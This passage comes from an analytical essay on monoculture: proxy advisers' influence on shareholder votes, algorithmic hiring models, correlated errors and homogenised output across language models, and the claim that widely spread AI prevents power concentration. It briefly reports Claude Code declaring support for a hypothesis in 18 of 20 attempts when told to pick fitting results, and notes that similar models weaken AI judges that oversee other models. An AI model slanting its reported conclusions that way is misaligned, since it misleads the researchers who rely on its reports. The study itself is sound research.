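Lux and colleagues rely partly on a comparison with individual investors, who mostly don't see ISS's advice. ISS's opposition was associated with a 50.7-point fall in support among institutions but only a 1.8-point fall among individuals. Lux and colleagues argue that if ISS were simply recognising bad proposals, individuals would have turned against them too. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because individuals may pay less attention than institutions to a proposal's quality.

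Malenko and Shen (2018) described a better test to the SEC, using a rule that ISS followed in 2010 and 2011. If a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the industry medians, ISS looked more closely at its executives' pay. Companies just below the cutoff were almost the same as those just above it, but their chance of a negative recommendation was about 25% rather than 10%. Malenko and Shen could therefore attribute any sudden drop in support at the cutoff to ISS. They estimated that a negative recommendation cut support by 25 percentage points. Since the chance of a negative recommendation rose by 15 points at the cutoff, this implies that average support fell there by just under 4 points.

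They also tested whether the rule caused the drop. The drop vanished in 2012, when ISS stopped using the rule, and didn't appear at cutoffs that ISS had never used. Chief executives' pay changed smoothly across the real cutoff, so companies just above and below it paid similarly. ISS's influence was stronger where many small or short-term institutions owned the shares, as the conditions predict.

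The 25-point figure strictly applies only to pay votes at companies near the cutoff. Malenko and Shen thought it might hold more widely because a simple comparison of votes across their sample, which doesn't correct for shared opinion, gave nearly the same answer. If large shareholders had researched the companies and reached the same conclusions as ISS, that comparison should have overstated ISS's influence. Their explanation is that ISS applied one set of standards to every company, while the large shareholders studied each one. If so, ISS was still adding an independent opinion, though not necessarily a good one.

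Other estimates are lower. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, Choi, Fisch and Kahan controlled for company features that investors care about and concluded that ISS shifts only 6% to 10% of votes. They thought much of its influence came from gathering information that its clients considered important. Shu compared how clients and other investors voted on the same proposals, so differences in proposal quality could not explain the results. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against that director. The gap for Glass Lewis's clients was 13 points. Some of this may be because funds choose advisers whose views they already share.

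Shu also found an influence that none of the six conditions covers. Some funds buy advice from both firms but vote through only one firm's software. Those on ISS's system agreed with ISS 13 points more, and those on Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more. This is probably because following the adviser whose software they use takes less effort, although funds may also pick the software of the adviser they trust more. Convenience may therefore belong on the list of conditions.

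If a quarter of the votes all follow the adviser, its side wins whenever just over a third of the other votes agree. In practice most pay plans pass easily, and 67.6% is still a majority, so ISS seldom decides the result. But according to Malenko and Shen, investors and companies treat opposition above 20% as a sign of serious dissatisfaction, and companies often change their pay practices afterwards. Votes on shareholders' own proposals are closer, and in recent seasons nearly a quarter of these proposals have passed or failed by a margin of 10% or less.

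### When the companies become alike

The advisers' guidelines may have done more to make companies alike than to make investors alike. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Seven Questions About Proxy Advisors*, report that 72% of listed companies in one survey reviewed an adviser's policies on pay, and many of those changed their pay plans as a result. In another survey, about half said that, to avoid a negative recommendation, they had paid their chief executive less than they otherwise would have. Other researchers have found that chief executives' pay has come to vary less between companies of similar size in the same industry, and that the mix of salary, bonus and shares has become more standard. They name the advisers as one cause of each change.

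Much the same happened in structured finance, where issuers designed securities around the rating agencies' software. People who are being judged learn what earns a good verdict and adapt to it, which can spread a standard to others who never bought the advice.

Both pay studies associate standardisation with lower value for shareholders. The evidence on the advice itself is mixed. Larcker and two colleagues found in 2013 that companies whose option plans met ISS's criteria had lower returns and lost more employees. Another study found that ISS's recommendations in contested elections were associated with higher returns. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* found that an adviser's influence can raise a company's value if its shareholders are dispersed, but neither helps nor harms where shareholders have their own reasons to do research. This makes sense, because a small investor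 who would otherwise vote blindly gives up no judgement of their own by following an adviser.

The two advisers sometimes disagree. In 2024 the medical company AtriCure asked shareholders to approve a change that would shield its officers from some lawsuits. Glass Lewis opposed the change and ISS supported it. Lux and colleagues think that reasonable analysts could take either side, but each adviser gave all its clients one answer, including those who would have preferred the other. Investors also influence the advisers. Shu found that advisers were more likely to change a recommendation if many investors had rejected the previous one.

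### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The arrangement began to break up just as the evidence on it was becoming clear. ISS applied about 480 customised voting policies in 2025. That October, Glass Lewis announced that from the 2027 season it would replace its single standard recommendation with advice based on each client's own policy. In December, President Trump ordered the SEC's chairman to review the agency's rules on proxy advisers. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business and Wells Fargo's wealth management business, which together manage over $7 trillion, said they were replacing outside advisers with their own AI-driven systems.

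JPMorgan has more than one reason to dislike the advisers. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, says they make mistakes and encourage laziness, but they had also told shareholders to vote against his pay. Still, the bank's decision supports the idea that investors with the most resources depend least on the tool. Its effect on the variety of votes depends on how many other investors follow and what their systems are built from.

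On 5 August 2026 the US Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it had no plans to challenge ISS's business. It cited the industry's concentration, according to Godoy (2026) in *US Justice Department raises antitrust concerns over proxy advisers*. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the department did not accuse ISS of breaking the law, and that it said voting on an adviser's recommendation doesn't in itself raise competition concerns. In September Glass Lewis merged with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company, according to Dina (2026) in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*.

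The most useful change for testing the conditions came in December. Larcker and Tayan had understood the SEC to require institutions to vote on everything, and suggested that this might have inflated demand for advice. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports new guidance that investment advisers don't have to vote every proxy. Index fund firms can abstain, pass the decision to their clients, or use mirror voting, casting their shares in the same proportions as other shareholders. A mirrored vote adds no information, but it can't change which side wins, so it does less harm than a vote copied from an adviser who is wrong.

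If funds followed ISS and Glass Lewis mainly because of the rules, robo-voting should fall quickly from 2027. If they did so mainly to save money, many will probably keep voting as their adviser suggests. Researchers may have trouble telling which reason mattered more, because ISS's recommendations have disappeared from the databases they used.

So far the evidence best supports the condition about checking. Large and small funds faced the same rules and had the same two suppliers, but the funds that could afford their own research followed the suppliers' advice much less. The rules explain why there was a market for advice, but not why some funds relied on it more than others.

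### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

A shared tool can harm a group even when it never fails. In Braess's paradox, a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver has good reason to use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) finds the same effect in a simple model of hiring.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an outside vendor's algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available.

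Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. These percentages come from the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for an evaluator and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

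| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gets a better employee by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 61.8 each. They would have got 62.1 each if both had kept their evaluators.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice, so one mistake about the best candidate can affect both decisions. With separate evaluators, the second firm judges the candidates independently and sometimes finds somebody the first firm missed. The best candidate ends up with neither job 12.7% of the time if both firms use the algorithm, compared with 11.6% if both use evaluators.

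Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result from two assumptions. The first is that if two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. A firm would therefore rather have an independent ranking than share its rival's, if the two are equally accurate. The other is that the second firm to hire does better when the first used a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left.

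The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as an evaluator. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own evaluator. The algorithm then improves until that firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does as well on average as a firm with an evaluator does against a rival with the algorithm. But a firm with an evaluator would do better if its rival also used an evaluator, because the rival would be weaker competition. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but the two together are still worse off than if both used evaluators.

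The effect in the example is only about 0.5%. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4% in one with two firms and about 0.2% in one with three. The effect disappears once the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, and some models of error don't produce it. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better using its rival's ranking than an independent one of the same accuracy. The result therefore proves that harm is possible without a shock, but not that it is common or large.

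*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on the loss. It allows any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. If no firm can gain by switching to another source of advice, the firms together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. The argument starts from the candidates hired in that best arrangement. If firms have already hired at least half of those candidates' value, the limit holds. If they haven't, they could reach the rest by switching, so firms with no reason to switch must already be doing about as well.

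A guarantee of half is weak, and it holds only if, for any two candidates, each ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as advice becomes more systematically biased, and without any such assumption there is no guarantee. Credit ratings in 2006 show that a whole market's advice can be wrong in the same direction about the same kind of asset.

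### The defence of a shared algorithm

Raghavan later examined the wider case against monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden, and they found much of it unconvincing. They first warn against a quick analogy with farming. A disease that kills one plant in a uniform field can kill them all, but a hiring algorithm can't reject everybody, because firms still have jobs to fill.

One objection to monoculture is that it excludes people. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Kyle Behm, whom one firm after another rejected. All of them used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

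A smaller example shows that the risk to each person can also be the same. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and nothing is known about the algorithms, so any ranking is equally likely. With one shared algorithm, a given candidate gets no job in two of the six possible rankings. With two separate algorithms, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three. A candidate whom both separate algorithms rank second can still get no job, because the firms may have different favourites.

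How a shared algorithm affects a particular group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, using a single one would be sure to exclude a group, while using separate ones might not. If no algorithm were that biased, a single one could never exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could through bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

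That answers the concern about how many people are excluded better than it answers Behm's complaint, which was that one mistake followed the same person everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would update its ranking as candidates change, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same people jobless year after year. Both points are reasonable, but a candidate marked down for something permanent would still be worse off under a single algorithm than under several that disagreed.

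Hedden and Raghavan also reject objections about agency, meaning people's control over their own prospects. One worry, that candidates couldn't learn from a rejection and do better elsewhere, applies only to an algorithm that ignores what people can change, such as their education. The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. Candidates could also game one of many algorithms, and Hedden and Raghavan think the details determine which system rewards gaming more.

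When firms replace their own estimates with a shared one, they can lose information. In one simulation, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of their quality. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate. But firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates hired the best people, because every decision drew on what all the firms knew. So a single algorithm can match or beat several different ones if it combines their information.

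A shared tool may also stop people from trying unfamiliar options. If a good candidate does badly at first, a shared algorithm may stop recommending that person to everyone, while separate algorithms would each give them another chance. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than one group to identify the better of two options if everyone always picks whichever has done best so far. They consider this perhaps the strongest objection to shared algorithms. But they see remedies, since most large online platforms deliberately test some less promising options, and users with unusual tastes test some options for everyone else.

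Hedden and Raghavan admit that the combined algorithm may not be feasible. Somebody would have to collect every hiring manager's opinion, which might cost as much as the algorithm was supposed to save. The algorithm also works only if the sources it combines contain different information. An average of the three big agencies' mortgage ratings would have repeated the assumption the agencies shared.

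*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether several AI models trained on the same data can avoid failing on the same cases. If the failures come from random choices during training, training again can help. But if the data contain nobody from a particular group, every model may reject that group's members. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of missing it. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and training more models on the original sample would not reduce it.

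Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can hire good candidates its rivals have overlooked. But competition protects variety only if somebody profits from being right alone. Some investors did avoid the mortgage losses by looking where others hadn't, whereas economics textbook publishers earned more by publishing books like Samuelson's than by correcting the Soviet forecast.

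Their defence is strongest for jobs, loans and college places, where giving one to one person leaves fewer for others. They acknowledge that it doesn't apply to film awards, since every jury could honour the same actor. Most of the historical cases look more like the awards. One newspaper printing the false armistice report didn't stop others from printing it, and every school in a country could teach the same mistake.

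### The standards that nobody remembers

These precedents are a biased sample, because historians and security experts mostly study shared tools that went wrong. The false armistice is famous, but people rarely write about the accurate dispatches that arrived from the AP every day. Millions of people also rely on common time zones, units of measurement and shipping container sizes without visible harm.

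Studying only the disasters can be misleading. Suppose that ten of 200 shared tools cause a disaster, and that eight of those ten had few suppliers. A historian who studies the disasters will notice that 80% of them involved few suppliers. If 100 of the 200 tools had few suppliers, then 8% of those failed, compared with 2% of the rest, and the historian is right to suspect that having few suppliers raises the risk. If 160 had few suppliers, then 5% of each group failed, and the number of suppliers made no difference. The disasters look the same in both cases, so the historian has to count the tools that didn't fail to tell the cases apart.

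This bias also affects the evidence on proxy advisers, since researchers studied them partly because companies complained. It matters less for studies that compare users within one case. Djourelova compared newspapers that relied on the AP to different degrees, Cantoni and colleagues compared pupils on either side of a textbook change, and Malenko and Shen compared companies on either side of a cutoff. These methods work without a disaster and can measure what a tool does to its users, but they can't measure how often shared tools cause serious harm.

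The record can also be biased in the opposite direction. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the losses in their model can persist at a low level without any shock to draw attention to them. A standard that has never visibly failed may still have caused losses, such as candidates nobody hired or subjects every newspaper neglected. Because people count disasters but miss small losses, the record could make shared tools look either more dangerous or safer than they are.

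Many of the harmless standards also settle few questions that call for judgement. A railway gauge determines which trains fit the track but not where they should go. Vladislav Kononov compared Russia's single history textbook to the multiplication table, but a pupil can check the table by counting and can't check an official account of a war that way. These examples fit the conditions about verdicts and checking, but they were hand-picked, as were the disasters. A fair test would need shared tools chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a way to measure small losses as well as large ones.

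## How alike do users of the same foundation models become?

Foundation models are easier to compare than newspapers or banks, because a researcher can put the same question to hundreds of them. Most of the evidence is therefore about the models. There is much less about the people and organisations that use them, who may edit an answer, ignore it or ask for something different. The results also depend on the baseline, since two models may look very alike compared with a pair that answers at random, but much less alike compared with two people answering the same question.

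### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It leaves out questions that both answer correctly, because the models may have nothing in common except knowing the answer. The answers come from two public collections of test results, Stanford's HELM and a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

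| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them on different designs. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, so a customer who used one to check the other would almost never have caught these errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

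In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors tested the idea that shared parts produce shared results, and their results for foundation models were mixed. A much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues supports the idea, but they also found similarity that no known shared part explains.

Shared mistakes weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in models' mistakes after allowing for chance, and found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

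Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the pairs. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for the effective number of independent actors, the 20 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because any oddity in the human ratings counts as an error that all the models share.

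They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used one of the language models, picked at random, about 20% got no interview, as many as if only five or six firms had ranked applicants at random. But random ranking is a weak baseline, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job and 20 careful human recruiters would also have rejected many of them.

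### How much of the agreement comes from hard questions?

The comparison with random guessing has a similar weakness, since some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy, and each model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard, and each gets 50% right. The models still average 70%, and their successes are otherwise unrelated, but they are now both right or both wrong on 66% of the questions.

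Test questions can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model missed. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test rather than from shared mistakes.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two collections that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used. They estimated how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was, then looked for agreement between models beyond what these estimates would predict. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Some remained in the Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who had built them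 than to what they were good at.

The HELM result doesn't prove that those models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated when analysed alone but alike once other companies' models were included. HELM contains only models from a fairly narrow group of developers, so they may be independent, or they may be so similar that the method can't detect it. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. Kohli's earlier test of nine models also allowed for hard questions, but most of the correlation remained, so how alike models appear depends on the test as well as the method.

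Whether to count shared failures caused by hard questions depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who takes a majority vote among five models gets a wrong answer whenever most of them fail together, whatever the reason. Someone deciding whether to replace two of the models with people or different kinds of models needs to know whether the replacements would fail on the same questions. The programs that Knight and Leveson's programmers wrote separately also sometimes failed together.

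### Similar phrases and ideas

Many requests to AI models have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 such requests from real conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. A separate program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity score, close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

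Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers from a single model were usually more similar. Some answers from different models matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models in the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

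For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but noted that this was only a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they would score higher even if they expressed different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using many of the original answers. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues found between models.

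Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all the pairs in the original study. The models' answers are therefore more alike than the request alone would make them, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Reading the answers is a more direct test than comparing their embeddings. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to identify the image in each answer. Among 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river, only about 3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many images. In a newer set of 15 models, 80% of answers used a river. The claim of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were more concentrated on one image than that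 claim implied.

Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other topics would have made a weaker example. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Researchers would need people's answers to the same request to know whether the models are narrower than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from AI.

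*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were, even after allowing for the structure of the answers. This is better evidence of homogenization than similarity scores without a human reference, though creativity tests are very different from the letters and reports that most people write with AI.

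Users can recover some variety by changing the request. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to answer as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers too unclear to classify roughly doubled.

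### Where the similarity comes from

The first and largest stage of training a language model produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. Further training, usually called alignment, teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared models' output with the text available for training and found the output narrower. For example, models wrote only positive reviews of some books that had a mixed reception. Wu and colleagues thought alignment was probably the cause. The narrower output was sometimes better, because the models wrote efficient code more often.

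Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested four models after each stage of alignment, using the 100 requests from the study by Jiang and colleagues. A model's answers to the same request were already very similar after the first stage, which taught it to follow instructions. Later stages, in which developers reward preferred answers, added little to the similarity.

They then trained a small base model themselves, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they would test or used images that might influence the answers, but the trained model still had a favourite image for four of the topics. They then added one more metaphor for each topic. When it used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, compared with 1% to 12% when it used the sixth favourite. A single food metaphor,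 such as comparing time to a sandwich, had no effect. However, the model did start comparing time to a sandwich after five to seven repetitions, so their conclusion that such training can amplify similarity but not introduce it is too strong.

Base models showed the same preferences when the request resembled a conversation with an assistant. A base model from Meta's Llama family completed a metaphor about time in many ways when the text only introduced the metaphor, but 87% of its completions used a river when the text began "Sure! Happy to help". Base models from two other families, OLMo and Qwen, tended to call time a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

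So part of the similarity seems to come from patterns in human writing that different developers' models have all learned. A customer who changes supplier may get the thief metaphor instead of the river, but will probably still get the bridge metaphor. The evidence is narrow. The experiments on base models and on added examples covered only five metaphor topics, and only one small model received the extra training. Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the training text, and their preliminary check suggested that how often a phrase appears there isn't enough to predict which phrases a model will use most.

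### What people do with the output

Similar model output doesn't necessarily make finished work similar. The best field evidence comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, which covers 61,565 programs submitted to 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026. It compared the programs in each contest by their text and by what the code seemed designed to do. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the text became steadily more alike, but the trend in how similar the approaches were didn't change significantly.

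The programs converged most in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning algorithms, the main decision in these contests, didn't converge. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a starting value for random numbers used 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that was already popular among programmers. Contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT also became more alike in style, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain the change.

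The evidence that approaches became more alike is weaker than the evidence for style. Contests with more comments that looked AI-written also had more similar approaches on one of the two measures, but the link was only about half as strong as for style. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something others missed, while an office worker drafting a routine report has little reason to be different. The study's explanation is that people make the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. If so, approaches will converge wherever users don't mind how a task gets done.

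*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* also summarises evidence on other kinds of work. Stories that people wrote with AI-generated ideas were more alike, and writing style has become less varied across social media, news and scientific articles since ChatGPT's release. But a recent experiment found that ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas. On a large digital art platform, AI image tools reduced some kinds of variety and increased others.

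There is less evidence on decisions, and it is also mixed. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 field study by Cao and co-authors, which found that access to generative AI made behaviour in cryptocurrency markets more alike. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and co-authors, which found no more homogenization when AI took part in bargaining than when people bargained with each other.

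### Research by AI agents

AI agents that carry out a whole task leave people fewer choices to make. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two of them, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already answered from the same data. Each agent did the study 20 times from the same instructions, with no memory of earlier attempts.

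Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical analyses per attempt, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more diverse.

Codex looks worse on their measure of overlap between analyses, which compares 174 choices, such as which countries to include and which variables to control for. Two analyses that match on every choice score 1.

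| Analyses compared | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Human teams with each other | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code with itself | about 0.45 |
| Codex with itself | 0.70 |
| Claude Code with Codex | 0.55 |
| Human teams with Claude Code | 0.38 |
| Human teams with Codex | 0.45 |

Codex ran about as many analyses as the human teams did, but its analyses were much more alike. Codex and Claude Code also resembled each other more than either resembled people, although different companies make them. Both agents used a narrower range of countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe in at least one analysis, compared with 10% of Claude Code's attempts and 5% of Codex's. In practice, researchers would each give an agent different instructions, which would probably produce more variety than this experiment did.

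The instructions could also make conclusions uniform without changing the analyses much. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support for it in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2, although its estimates barely changed. Codex did so in 5, up from 3. If many users wanted the same answer, Claude Code could have given it to nearly all of them, even while analyzing the question in many different ways.

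### Does variety return when it pays?

People may accept similar answers until they benefit from being different. To test this, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 Americans for one example in each of 12 categories, such as cities, colours or letters of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were offered a reward for matching another participant's answer, and the rest for giving a different one. The people could win real money, while the models were only told of a reward. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

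| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When rewarded for being different, the models agreed less than half as often as before, but two copies of one model still agreed about seven times as often as two people. The rate varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself only 11% of the time when rewarded for being different, while Google's Gemma 3 agreed with itself 93% of the time, whatever the reward.

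The task is easy for anyone who can choose at random, because two participants who each pick one of the 26 letters this way match only about 4% of the time. Without randomness, two copies of the same model with the same instructions must give the same answer. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but a copy that reasons in the same way may well make the same obscure choice. The models matched less often when they were told to list many answers and then pick one at random. A setting that makes their output more random also reduced matches, but it made them worse at matching when matching was rewarded.

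Using two different models brought agreement down from 27% to 9%, which suggests that using a variety of suppliers helps. But no colour or city was better than any other in this game. Firms choosing between job applicants, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, may also gain by choosing differently, but they all have reasons to prefer the best applicant.

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 shippers, each run by a language model, chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. The companies differed in price, reliability and capacity. Each shipper ranked three of them, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. Companies that had to turn loads away raised their prices.

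On the first day, 14 to 37 of the 50 shippers, depending on the run, had the same first choice of trucker. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the same favourite when they faced the same truckers. The three most popular truckers got 79% of first choices that day. The top three's share settled at about 42% after the first week or so. Random choice would have given 18%.

Most of this correction came from the market's rules. Full trucks forced shippers to try their other choices, which gave work to newcomers without customer ratings. Rising prices sped up the change, but when Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price rises to a fifth of their normal speed, the first day's favourite ended with about the same share as at normal speed. The correction left shippers worse off, since the average price nearly doubled and their gains from trade halved.

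Mixing models from the three companies lowered the top three truckers' final share only from 46% to 41%, which could have been chance in so few runs. Showing shippers each trucker's remaining capacity lowered it to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains. Like the quantitative funds of August 2007, the shippers had been unable to see how crowded their choice was. The models weren't necessarily choosing badly. In the market that Ezaki and colleagues describe most fully, the favourite was the cheapest of the very reliable truckers, and crowding was even greater when every shipper used a simple scoring rule. The simulation had no human shippers, so it doesn't show how much less they would have crowded.

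### Which kinds of uniformity are shown, and which are assumed

Researchers have shown that different companies' models often choose the same wrong answers, and that models give more similar answers than people do to open questions in creativity tests and simple naming games. Programmers' styles in contests have also become more alike since AI assistants arrived. Researchers still disagree about how many of the shared wrong answers arise because the models are alike, and how many because the questions would mislead almost anyone.

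The claim that organisations using the same model make the same decisions is still mostly an assumption. The hiring and freight results come from simulations, and Cao and co-authors' study of cryptocurrency markets is the closest of these studies to a field test. None of the studies followed similar organisations over time to see whether the decisions of those sharing a model became more alike than the decisions of those using different models. Nor did any measure whether people who read similar AI answers come to hold similar beliefs. The Chinese textbook reform suggests that a common source can shift average opinion, but pupils had to learn that textbook for an examination, and chatbot users have no such requirement.

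## Where does the analogy to foundation models fail?

Some people hope that spreading AI widely will stop any one company, government or set of values from gaining permanent control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". A month earlier, according to Parekh's *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future* (2026), Altman had said he would rather see "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than a single, vastly cleverer one. He reasoned that society is robust because many people keep each other in check. OpenAI benefits from this view because it sells access to AI, but others share the view. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has argued that only decentralising access to AI and its use can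 reduce the concentration of power.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Many people and organisations will have access to capable AI.
2. They will use it for different ends and go on judging for themselves.
3. Actors like these will notice and resist any attempt to gain lasting power or impose one set of values.
4. So no such attempt will succeed for long.

The precedents count against the second half of premise 2. Conservative and liberal newspapers printed the same AP copy without changing sides, and banks that held the same mortgage securities still competed for customers. Their goals stayed different, but their judgement became less independent. This loss of independence is enough to weaken premise 3, because people have to notice a grab for power before they can resist it, and opponents with different goals can all miss it if they rely on the same model and it misinterprets the evidence.

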